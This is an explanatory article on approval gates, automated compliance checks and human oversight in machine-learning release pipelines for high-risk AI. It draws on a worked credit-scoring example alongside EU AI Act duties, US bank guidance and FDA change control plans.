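# Human approval gates and automated compliance checks in machine-learning pipelines for high-risk AI

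## What an approval gate is and where it sits in the pipeline

An approval gate is a point in a software process that a change cannot pass until a named person approves it. In machine learning, the change is usually a new version of a model, which is a file of numbers, fitted to past data, that a program uses to score or classify new cases. Many organisations release models through a machine learning operations (MLOps) pipeline, an automated sequence that prepares the data, trains the model, tests it, releases it and monitors it afterwards. *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)* (Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl, 2023) defines MLOps as an engineering practice that bridges the gap between developing a machine-learning product and operating it. An approval gate pauses the pipeline until a person approves the change. Pipelines can also include automated checks, which are tests that return pass or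 fail without human involvement and can block the release if the model fails.

Approval gates and automated compliance checks matter most for high-risk AI systems, which are those that law or regulators subject to stricter duties, chiefly under the EU AI Act. They include systems for credit scoring, hiring and many medical uses. Automation makes it easier to release any new version of such a model, including a bad one.

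### Origins

Approval gates are based on separation of duties. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, describes this as a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve a change, so that no individual controls a process from end to end. IT departments often met the requirement with a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team that approves changes to production (the live environment that customers use). DORA now recommends review by a colleague during development instead, because it found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. But DORA studied software in general, and a colleague who can review code may not be able to judge whether a statistical model is sound.

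Banks had to face that second problem early. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, and its *Risk Modeling* bulletin (2000) listed credit scoring among the routine uses of models. Under the bulletin, an independent validation unit or an outside reviewer was to document the tests and the reasons for concluding that a model was valid before it entered production. Internal audit was to verify that no model went live without the unit's formal approval. The OCC also advised banks to send every later change to independent review, because a modest adjustment to an assumption about interest-rate volatility could hide trading losses or a breach of risk limits, and senior managers would probably not notice.

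The OCC replaced the bulletin in 2011 with guidance developed jointly with the Federal Reserve, which the US agencies replaced in April 2026. The current version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is looser. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and sets suitable controls, such as limits on use. Departing from the guidance does not in itself bring supervisory criticism. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and defines approval more clearly, with a model approver whose role is distinct from the reviewer's.

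### One version's path through the pipeline

Suppose a lender's credit-scoring model handles 200,000 loan applications a year and approves half of them. If the lender retrains the model every month, each version scores about 16,700 applications and approves about 8,300 of them. Retraining this often more or less forces the lender to automate. Google Cloud's *MLOps* guide describes an entirely manual process, in which data scientists hand a finished model to engineers, and notes that teams working this way deploy a new version only a couple of times a year.

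Suppose a scheduler starts the pipeline on 1 June. The pipeline collects recent applications and repayment records and tests them before training. Google Cloud distinguishes between two problems the tests can find. If the data no longer fit the expected schema, for instance because a column is missing, the pipeline should stop so that the team can investigate. If the data fit the schema but their statistical properties have shifted, the world may have changed, which is a reason to retrain. The distinction is not always clear. If a branch system starts sending monthly income in the annual-income field, applicants could appear to have become poorer, and retraining on those data would build the error into the model.

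Training involves few new choices because the data scientists settled the algorithm and its main settings in earlier experiments. The pipeline records the data and code used and the results. It then tests the June version on data held back from training and compares it with the version in use. Google Cloud also recommends checking that performance is consistent across segments of the data, since a better average can hide a worse result for, say, self-employed applicants.

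Software teams call the tooling around these steps continuous integration and continuous delivery, or CI/CD. Continuous integration automatically builds and tests each change when someone submits it. In machine learning, the tests cover data and models as well as code. Continuous delivery moves changes that pass the tests towards live use.

The June version next goes into the model registry, the catalogue that stores each version with its test results and approval status. This is where many approval gates sit. In Amazon's SageMaker service, as AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains, a version can wait in the registry as "PendingManualApproval", and a change to "Approved" can start deployment without any further step. The gate is then a single field in a database, so it matters a good deal who has permission to edit that field. (Proving that the file which later runs is the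 file someone approved takes signatures and digests.)

A new version can be released to production in stages. In a canary deployment, it decides a small share of real cases. A shadow deployment runs it on real cases without using its scores in decisions. *AI Application Operations* (2026) treats the metrics from either as gates for promotion or rollback (returning to the previous version). If the lender gives the June version 5 per cent of its traffic, the version decides about 190 applications a week. That is enough to reveal a crash or a wildly different approval rate, but not whether the version approves the right applicants, because borrowers take months to default.

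After release, monitoring looks for drift, a change over time in the data the model receives or in how well it performs, and the findings feed into the next round of training. Part of this work has to come earlier, however. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on pipeline engineering, sets out the evidence that each stage hands to a later gate:

- The data stage supplies a validated dataset version, a quality report and a record of where the data came from.
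- Training supplies the evaluation metrics and marks the version as a candidate for promotion.
- Monitoring supplies the thresholds for drift, delay and errors.
- The last stage assembles a release bundle with the final decision and a version to roll back to, and it ends in production approval or a blocked release.

That list includes monitoring thresholds as an input to the release decision, so the lender's approver should see the alarm limits for the June version before it goes live.

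### Checks, gates and alerts

People often use "gate" for three arrangements with quite different effects. Suppose the May version approved 38 per cent of applicants under 25 and the June version would approve 31 per cent.

With an automated check, the lender sets a limit in advance, perhaps a fall of five percentage points. If the fall is seven, the pipeline stops, whatever the reason. With an approval gate, the pipeline pauses until a named person looks at the figure and approves or refuses the version. She may approve it if, for example, she learns that the lender has just withdrawn its student loan and decides that this explains the fall. With an alert, a message appears in a team channel and the release continues whether or not anyone reads it.

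An alert is useful after release, when there is often nothing left to block, but it should not count as a control on release. A review that happens afterwards is not an approval gate either. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a design for compliance pipelines, pauses execution for human approval when an action is irreversible, but lets reversible actions of moderate risk proceed and queues them for review within a set time.

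The registry may not show whether a model passed a human approval gate or an automated check. AWS points out that a person can set the status to "Approved" by hand, or code can set it based on a test result. The recorded status is the same either way, so an organisation that claims human approval also needs a record of who made the change.

Automated checks suit decisions where the organisation can agree on a limit beforehand, but some decisions can't be made by applying a limit. For example, OSFI allows a model with known weaknesses to be used if compensating measures are in place or if the people responsible justify using it anyway, and somebody has to judge whether the justification is good enough.

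Every blocking control also needs a rule for missing evidence. If the script that calculates approval rates by age group crashes and produces no result, a pipeline that checks only for failed tests will find none and release the model. A pipeline that fails closed requires a recorded pass, so it blocks the release. The same rule applies to human approval: if the approver is on holiday, the release stays blocked until they respond. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found this design in several proposals, including one that blocks promotion when evidence is missing or nobody can verify it. They also found that many of the studies offer architectures or prototypes and fewer test them in realistic production settings, so the case for failing closed rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

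The reasoning is fairly strong for the lender because blocking the June version leaves the May version running, which usually means using a slightly stale model for a few more days. Blocking does more harm when the new version is meant to fix a fault in the old one. For such cases the lender needs an emergency override, a recorded exception that lets a change go live before its normal approval.

### Milestones and the people who act at them

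Standard descriptions of the pipeline leave room for an approval gate but give little detail about who should give the approval. In the workflow that Kreuzberger and colleagues describe, a change of status from staging to production triggers deployment. They list seven roles, from business stakeholder to machine-learning engineer, none of which is a validator, compliance officer or auditor. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (Eken, Pallewatta, Tran and colleagues, 2024) does include compliance teams and data governance officers among the emerging roles. But human oversight is among the less covered topics in the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, and few of those studies give a concrete mechanism for assigning responsibility.

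Bank supervision fills much of this gap. OSFI distinguishes five roles. The developer builds and documents the model; the owner coordinates its development, deployment and upkeep; the reviewer assesses its soundness; the approver has authority to allow its use; and the user relies on its output. The owner may also be the developer, but review must be independent of development. The approver, which can be a committee, makes the decision, and the reviewer only recommends. Firms divide the work differently, and the table gives one allocation for the lender that fits these definitions.

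| Milestone | What the lender settles | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Use case accepted | The purpose of the score, how staff will use it and a provisional risk rating | Business owner proposes; compliance officer checks the legal position; approver accepts |
| Data signed off | Whether the data are accurate, representative, lawful to use and traceable to a source | Developer documents; compliance officer and business owner sign |
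| Model validated | Whether the method is sound and performance is good enough for the purpose | Independent validator tests, reports findings and recommends |
| Release | Whether this version may go live, and with what limits on its use | Approver decides, with the validator's report in hand |
| Major change | Whether a new data source, method or use calls for fresh validation | Business owner explains the need; validator reviews; approver decides |
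| Retirement | When use ends, and which version and documents to keep as a fallback | Business owner decides and warns users; developer archives |

The right-hand column leaves out the auditor because an auditor who approved releases would later have to judge their own decisions. The auditor instead checks, across all six milestones, that the others followed the lender's policy. The Federal Reserve likewise expects internal audit to evaluate these practices without duplicating them.

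The lender accepts the use case once, signs off each data source when it adds one, and makes a release decision every month. It is harder to decide whether each retrained version also counts as a changed model that needs new validation. When firms asked how a constantly changing model could satisfy an approval requirement, OSFI answered that institutions should set their own criteria for a material change.

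### Approving a release and overseeing decisions in use

"Human oversight" can also refer to oversight after these steps. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". They must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes credit scoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page.

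At the lender, release approval involves twelve decisions a year about model versions, while oversight in use covers 200,000 decisions about applicants. An underwriter who notices that the model refused an applicant because of a debt already repaid can overturn that refusal without changing how the model scores anyone else. The person who approved the June version could not have seen this case because the release bundle contains only totals and averages.

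Underwriters reviewing individual cases can also miss an error in the model. Suppose the June version wrongly refuses 1 per cent of applicants, about 167 people a month. Each of twenty underwriters would see about eight of these cases among more than 800, and probably none of them would notice a pattern. Comparing the June and May versions before release is more likely to reveal the error.

Neither job can replace the other, and a pipeline covers only one of them. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, draws a similar boundary, with MLOps covering training, deployment, monitoring and retraining, but not how staff validate outputs in their daily work or who is accountable for them. The two jobs connect when someone stops the model, because the lender then needs an earlier approved version to replace it. In AWS's project templates, changing a version's status from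 "Approved" to "Rejected" starts the deployment of the latest version that is still approved.

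## What the rules require before release

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as credit, hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley puts these delays at sixteen and twelve months. The dates are fixed, even if the technical standards meant to support the duties are unfinished by then.

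The lender is both a provider and a deployer under the Act because it built its own scoring model and uses it. According to the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the lender had bought the model, the vendor would normally be the provider and would have most of the duties described below.

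### Systems already in use

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk duties apply to a model already running when they begin only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The article does not define a significant change. One passage in the recital that explains the article is stricter, exempting a model only as long as its design "remains unchanged".

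Suppose the lender's model is in service in November 2027 and the lender keeps retraining it every month. If only the fitted numbers change, and the algorithm and inputs stay the same, the lender can reasonably argue that the design hasn't changed. It probably can't argue this if it adds data on customers' bank transactions as an input. All the duties would then apply at once, including the formal conformity assessment, and a lender that had built no controls would have to drop the change or build them in a hurry.

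Makers of regulated products do not yet know how far most of the duties below will apply to them. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit those duties for the products covered. The July amendment also moved machinery out of most of the Act and into its own sector's rules.

### What each duty means for the pipeline

Several duties apply before a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service, and the Act defines both events by the first supply or first use. Read literally, the Act requires the lender to test the model before its first release but not before releasing the version retrained in June. Other provisions cover most of this gap by requiring the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep the documentation current and keep accuracy consistent. The lender would struggle to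 show any of this without testing each version.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and take measures against them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must also test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A metric is the quantity measured, such as the approval rate for applicants under 25. The article does not define a probabilistic threshold, but a natural reading is a limit that allows for chance variation in the sample. For example, the lender might require 95 per cent confidence that the approval rate has fallen by less than five percentage points.

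The lender can prove that it set a limit before the test if it stores its limits in a system that dates every edit. The June version would cut the approval rate for under-25s by seven points. If the team sees this, raises the limit from five points to eight and reruns the test, the version passes, but not against a threshold defined beforehand. Article 9 does not state that a failed test must block the release. The lender could still conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, perhaps because it has withdrawn its student loan, but the record should then show that a person made that judgement.

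Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and as free of errors as possible. The lender learns who repays only among the 100,000 applicants it approves each year. The model also scores the 100,000 it refuses, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The European Commission's *Article 10* text requires the provider to identify such gaps and work out how to address them. The provider must also look for bias, especially "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This applies to the lender because an applicant whom the May version refuses cannot appear in later training data as someone who repaid. An automated check can count the missing outcomes but cannot fix the problem, so people have to decide whether to estimate them, buy data from a credit bureau or approve a few borderline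 applicants to see whether they repay.

Testing for bias may also require data that the lender normally can't use, such as ethnicity or health. The European Union moved the permission for this into a new Article 4a, which already applies. The lender may process such data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not do the job. It must restrict access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. So a monthly check by ethnic group can't simply read a permanent column in the training data. (Age is not one of these special categories, so the check on under-25s avoids the problem.)

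Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 11 Technical Documentation*). The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, including the system's version and its relation to previous versions. With twelve versions a year, staff writing this by hand would soon fall behind, but the pipeline can fill in much of it from the model registry. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

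Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figures. The provider declares its own accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. An automated check can easily compare a new version with those levels. Suppose the lender has declared that, 78 per cent of the time, the model ranks a borrower who repays above one who defaults. If a June version manages only 75 per cent, the lender can't release it under the same instructions. It has to hold the version back or change the declaration, and someone with authority should have to approve that change. The article also covers attacks, such as tampering with the training data.

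Article 17 requires a written quality management system. The parts that matter most for release are the procedures for managing modifications, the procedures for testing and validation, including how often to run them, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. According to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, financial institutions subject to EU requirements on internal governance count as having this system if they comply with those requirements, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. A bank may therefore find its rules on who approves a model change in financial law, while a company that sells hiring software has to write its own to meet Article 17.

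Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for monitoring the system after release. Under the European Commission's *Article 72* text, the plan is part of the technical documentation, which must exist before release, so the pipeline can block a first release that has no plan. However, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance and template, only three months before the duties begin for credit scoring. Article 72 itself has applied since August 2026, because the amendment postponed only three sections of Chapter III and this article is in Chapter IX. It has little effect yet, since the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

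Engineering guides to the Act also try to separate what software can check from what it can't. aai-institute's *Data Governance* identifies which parts of data governance suit automation and which don't. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, offers yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness test reports. A pipeline can easily check this, but the answer is yes even if the reports show terrible results, so the lender's check should also cover the results. The table applies the same split to all seven duties, using the lender's milestones.

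| Duty | Milestone | What a machine can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | Use case accepted; model validated; release | Every listed risk has a measure and a test; limits are older than the test run; results are within them | Which risks are foreseeable; whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Article 10: data | Data signed off | Missing or impossible values; recorded source; share of each group compared with real applicants | Whether the data represent refused applicants well enough; what to do about gaps |
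| Article 11: documentation | Release; major change | A complete file exists for this version; its figures match the registry | Whether the description is true and an outsider could understand it |
| Article 14: human oversight | Model validated; release | Overrides take effect; the stop function works | Whether underwriters understand the score and feel able to reject it |
| Article 15: accuracy and robustness | Model validated; release | Accuracy against the declared level; behaviour on faulty inputs; known security flaws | What level is appropriate for lending; which attacks are plausible |
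| Article 17: quality management | All six milestones, above all major change | Required steps ran in order; people with the right roles signed | Whether the procedures suit the risk; how to classify an unusual change |
| Article 72: monitoring | Release, then continuously | A plan exists; data arrive; alarms fire at their limits | Whether a worrying trend means the system no longer complies |

### Does Article 14 require approval of every deployment?

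Article 14 concerns human oversight of a system in use, so its wording does not support the claim in some compliance guides that it requires a person to approve every deployment. According to the European Commission's page, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override and stop it.

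These are all things an underwriter does with a running model. None of them concerns a new version that is waiting in a registry.

One paragraph of Article 14 requires human confirmation when a deployer uses remote biometric identification, for example to match a face on camera footage with a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to police, migration and border work where other law treats it as disproportionate. The requirement covers matches, not software releases. The paragraph also makes the broad reading of Article 14 less plausible, because the legislators specified how many people must confirm a match and that they must be competent, but wrote nothing similar for deployments.

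The guides' reading has some merit. The provider has to identify the oversight measures before release, so someone should check then that they exist and work. The lender might test whether an underwriter's override changes the decision, and whether applications go to manual review when someone stops the model. But much of this testing can be automated, and checking the oversight tools is much less than approving the whole release. aai-institute's *Human Oversight* similarly reads the article as requiring, among other things, a system that overseers can monitor and enough information to keep them from over-relying on it.

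Articles 9 and 17 are a better basis for an approval gate. Somebody has to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and a pipeline can only apply limits that people have already chosen. Article 17 adds the procedures for modifications and the assignment of responsibility. Together they come close to requiring that an identifiable person or committee decides on the first release. They do not settle whether a person must decide again every month, because the lender's management could arguably accept in advance the risk of any version that stays within set limits. (Whether a change counts as a substantial modification, and whether the lender planned for it beforehand, also matters here.)

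The lender's policy should cite the correct legal basis for the monthly sign-off, because this affects what evidence the lender collects. If the policy cites Article 14, the lender may collect twelve signatures a year and think it has dealt with human oversight. It could still have no record that its underwriters had the training, authority and support to overrule the model, which is the focus of Articles 14 and 26.

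### Bank guidance in the United States

The EU duties are binding, but none of the seven articles requires a system's testers to be independent of its builders. US bank regulators' guidance on model risk makes independence a central principle but isn't binding. The Federal Reserve calls the April 2026 version SR 26-2 and its 2011 predecessor SR 11-7.

Both versions rely on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Suppose a data scientist from another team finds that the June version of a model treats self-employed applicants badly, but the head of lending can ignore her report. She has the expertise and independence, but not the standing. An approval gate can help, because the model version stays blocked until the approver has dealt with her objection. The agencies do not insist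 on a separate validation department, because in their view the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the organisation is structured.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to smaller banks if their models are unusually widespread and complex or they do more than traditional community banking. The guidance covers credit-scoring models but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, fixed rules, generative AI (which produces text or images) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence). The agencies call the latter two "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave the choice of controls to each bank's governance. If the lender used a language model to read payslips and passed the incomes to its scoring model, the guidance would cover only the scoring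 model in that pipeline, though a misread payslip could easily lead to a wrong refusal.

Although the guidance sets no enforceable standards, examiners can act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, along with the model-risk booklet in the examiners' handbook. It also announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI, so the guidance's scope may change. For now, a US bank that wants a binding approval gate has to write it into its own policy.

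### Rules for US federal agencies

The US government set firmer rules for its own use of AI in April 2025, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, which roughly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, which includes the results of an independent review and a record of who accepts the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet them, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

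The memorandum does not apply to a private lender, but it would probably apply to an agency that scored applications for public loans. The recorded acceptance of risk is closer to a named person's approval than anything in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The waiver looks like the weak point because the official who grants it works for the agency that wants to use the system, although agencies must report waivers to OMB.

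### Technical standards

Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" are open to interpretation. The EU planned to supply the detail through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a provider following such a standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The standards are late, and the EU gave this as one of the main reasons for postponing the duties.

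The draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an article by the law firm CMS, explains that the draft turns Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the standards bodies have adopted it and the EU's Official Journal has cited it. Separate drafts, which were less far along, cover risk management (prEN 18228) and human oversight, along with logging and transparency (prEN 18229-1).

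The lender can't wait for the harmonised standards. Where they do not cover a requirement, Article 17 obliges the provider to set out in writing how it will comply instead. Even a finished standard is unlikely to set a numerical limit on how far approval rates for young applicants may fall. It makes sense for the lender to write down its limits and the reasons for them now, and match them to the standards later.

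ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI in which an organisation sets a policy, assigns roles, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. It would give the lender a ready-made structure for appointing approvers and keeping records, and much of it overlaps with Article 17. But it isn't a harmonised standard under the Act, so following it brings no presumption of conformity. It also applies to the organisation more than to any particular model, so a lender could follow it carefully and still release a version that falls short of its declared accuracy. Under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation largely chooses its own objectives and risk criteria, whereas Article 9 requires the lender to consider risks to applicants' rights even if those risks cost the lender nothing.

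## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

Suppose that, besides its twelve retrained versions, the lender makes about 300 smaller changes a year, such as edits to data scripts, updates to software libraries and adjustments to settings. If one approver reviews them all and has 150 hours a year to do it, she can spend just under half an hour on each. That is longer than she needs for a corrected chart label and far too short for a new data source. After seeing hundreds of harmless changes, she also has little reason to expect that the next one will be different. If automated checks can handle 290 of the changes, she has nearly seven hours for each of the other 22.

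### Sorting changes by their consequences

The lender can sort changes by how much harm they could do, how easily it could undo them, how unfamiliar they are and how many people they affect. The Federal Reserve uses similar ideas to rank whole models. A model is more "material", and needs more rigorous oversight, if it affects a larger portfolio or serves a more important purpose. But a highly material model also goes through many trivial changes, so the lender has to rank the changes too.

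The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it needs a person's approval. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores 600 or more. Raising the cut-off to 610 changes one number, but if it lowers the approval rate from 50 to 47 per cent, the lender refuses 6,000 more people a year. By contrast, rewriting a 2,000-line script that draws management charts doesn't affect anyone's application.

Reversibility is also harder to judge than it looks. The lender can restore the old cut-off in minutes, but that won't get back the flat a refused applicant lost in the meantime. If it lowers the cut-off instead, it can't call back the loans it has already paid out.

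Novelty matters because automated checks only cover failures that somebody thought of. By the twentieth retraining, the team has a fair idea of how retraining goes wrong, but it has no such experience to draw on the first time it uses data on customers' bank transactions.

The lender should use the highest of the four ratings to set a change's category, rather than averaging them. A change may be familiar, easy to undo and limited to 200 people, and still need approval if those people could lose their homes. The developer who wants the release shouldn't choose the category alone. The pipeline can do much of the classification based on what changed, such as the list of inputs or the cut-off, and send anything it can't classify to a person.

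### The EU's legal line

The lender can't choose which changes count as substantial modifications, because Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines them. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the formal procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, explains that a substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. If a third party made the change, that party becomes the provider.

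Whether a change was planned therefore makes a large difference. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are also not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The lender's model may not count as one that "continues to learn", because it stays fixed between monthly releases. The lender probably doesn't need to settle the point, since Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes from the definition of a substantial modification.

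The EU AI Act is less clear about what counts as a plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but its AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026.

CERRE gives several examples of changes that are hard to classify. An employer might retrain a recruitment tool on the latest twelve months of applications, extend it from entry-level jobs to all jobs, or lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The vendor might replace the tool's underlying language model. How a change is classified depends heavily on what the initial assessment covered, so a provider has a reason to define that assessment broadly. But the provider must then show at the outset that the system would remain compliant across everything the assessment covers. If a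 change does require a new assessment, the Commission's general guide to product rules allows the provider to keep tests and documents on anything the change did not affect.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the lender allows each version to rank borrowers up to half a percentage point less accurately than the one before. After six months, accuracy could fall from the declared 78 per cent to 75 without any version exceeding the limit. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become substantial, but acknowledges that this adds to the compliance burden.

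Comparing every version with a fixed reference, as well as with its predecessor, takes less effort. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both comparisons to control updates to medical AI. In a staged test, a new model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, detected 70.2 per cent of cases, above the hard minimum of 66 per cent but 2.1 points below the original model. The researchers had allowed a loss of only 1.5 points, so the system sent the model for clinical review.

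The legal test for a substantial modification doesn't determine who should approve a change. Raising the cut-off to 610 may not meet that test, but an approver should still review it because it would lead to 6,000 extra refusals.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical-device regulation in the United States has the most developed system for planning changes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device, which lets the manufacturer make the planned changes without applying again. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear machine-learning-enabled devices through its most common route in 2024. A manufacturer that retrained its model every month could hardly wait that long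 for each update.

The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and is not binding. It keeps the three parts that the FDA's 2024 version set out in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
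- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, evaluate performance and roll out the update. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the tests in the protocol will keep the device safe and effective.

The manufacturer first checks whether the plan covers a proposed change. If it does, and the manufacturer has followed the protocol, it can release the change and document its reasoning. If the plan doesn't cover the change, the manufacturer follows the ordinary rules on whether to apply again. A planned change that misses its acceptance criteria or departs from the protocol will probably need a new application, and releasing it without one would generally break US law. Rewriting the plan usually needs authorisation too, so a manufacturer can't just loosen a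 criterion after a failed test.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in use for Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, a change the manufacturer had specified beforehand. The protocol did not allow version 2 to be more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 at either detecting the disease or ruling it out.

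The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 44.6 per cent of cases, against 41.0 for version 1, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0 per cent of the other patients, against 86.6. The differences could be due to chance, but the results excluded a fall of ten percentage points. If a patient's lung capacity is missing, the software uses version 1.

A ten-point margin is generous for a tool that finds 41 per cent of cases, because it would allow the tool to miss nearly a quarter of the cases it now finds. Fixing the margin in advance stopped the manufacturer from choosing it to suit the result but did not make it strict, so the protection depends largely on how carefully the regulator reads the plan at the start.

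Few manufacturers had such plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 (16.7 per cent) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The FDA only finalised its guidance that December, so the share may well have risen since.

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists planned changes that include new inputs, a retrained or redesigned model and even a slightly wider use, such as an additional group of patients. But a manufacturer can only plan for changes it foresees. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, argue that makers of innovative devices often can't foresee them, and that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. The reform would bring such plans into EU device law, but legislators were still negotiating it in August 2026.

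### Changes that leave the model's weights alone

A pipeline that checks only for new model versions will miss many of the changes that matter in generative systems. Their behaviour also depends on the prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request), the settings and often an index of documents that the system searches for answers. All of these can change while the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same.

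*Governance-as-Code* describes an advisory chatbot whose team rebuilt its document index three times in six weeks without reassessing the system. The rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. The team also edited the prompt three times in eight weeks and recorded every edit, but none led to a compliance review.

The paper treats a rebuilt index as less than a substantial modification because the weights have not changed. This is doubtful, because Article 3(23) concerns changes to an AI system, and the model is only one part of that system. CERRE's list of changes that may affect compliance includes revised prompts, additional data sources and reconfigured safety filters. If invented answers more than double, the system may well fall below its declared accuracy. But the team can consider the legal question only if someone notices the change.

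The lender could have the same problem with its credit-scoring model. Suppose it uses a supplier's language model to read payslips, and an update makes the language model count annual bonuses as monthly pay. Applicants now appear to earn more and the scoring model approves more of them, but the registry shows no new version of the scoring model. CERRE describes a similar chain in a hospital, where the provider of a surgical risk score makes a planned update that improves the score's accuracy. A ward alarm that uses the score as an input may then be working outside the range for which the alarm's provider validated it.

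The lender should therefore treat the model, prompt, index, settings and supplier's model version as a single release. For each part the lender stores, the pipeline can compute a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, and open a review if it differs from the approved one. The lender can't do this for a model on the supplier's servers, but it can ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of updates. It can also run the same few hundred payslips through the reader every day to check whether the answers change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports a related idea from a 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative devices, which suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmark tests on modified devices.

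### Letting events trigger a review

An annual or quarterly review will come too late for many of these changes. *Governance-as-Code* instead starts a review when one of five drift signals appears:

- The system's outputs have shifted over the past 24 hours.
- The document index differs from the one that the team assessed.
- Someone has changed the prompt.
- Someone has changed an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model.
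- Monthly tests reveal an ability that the system did not have before.

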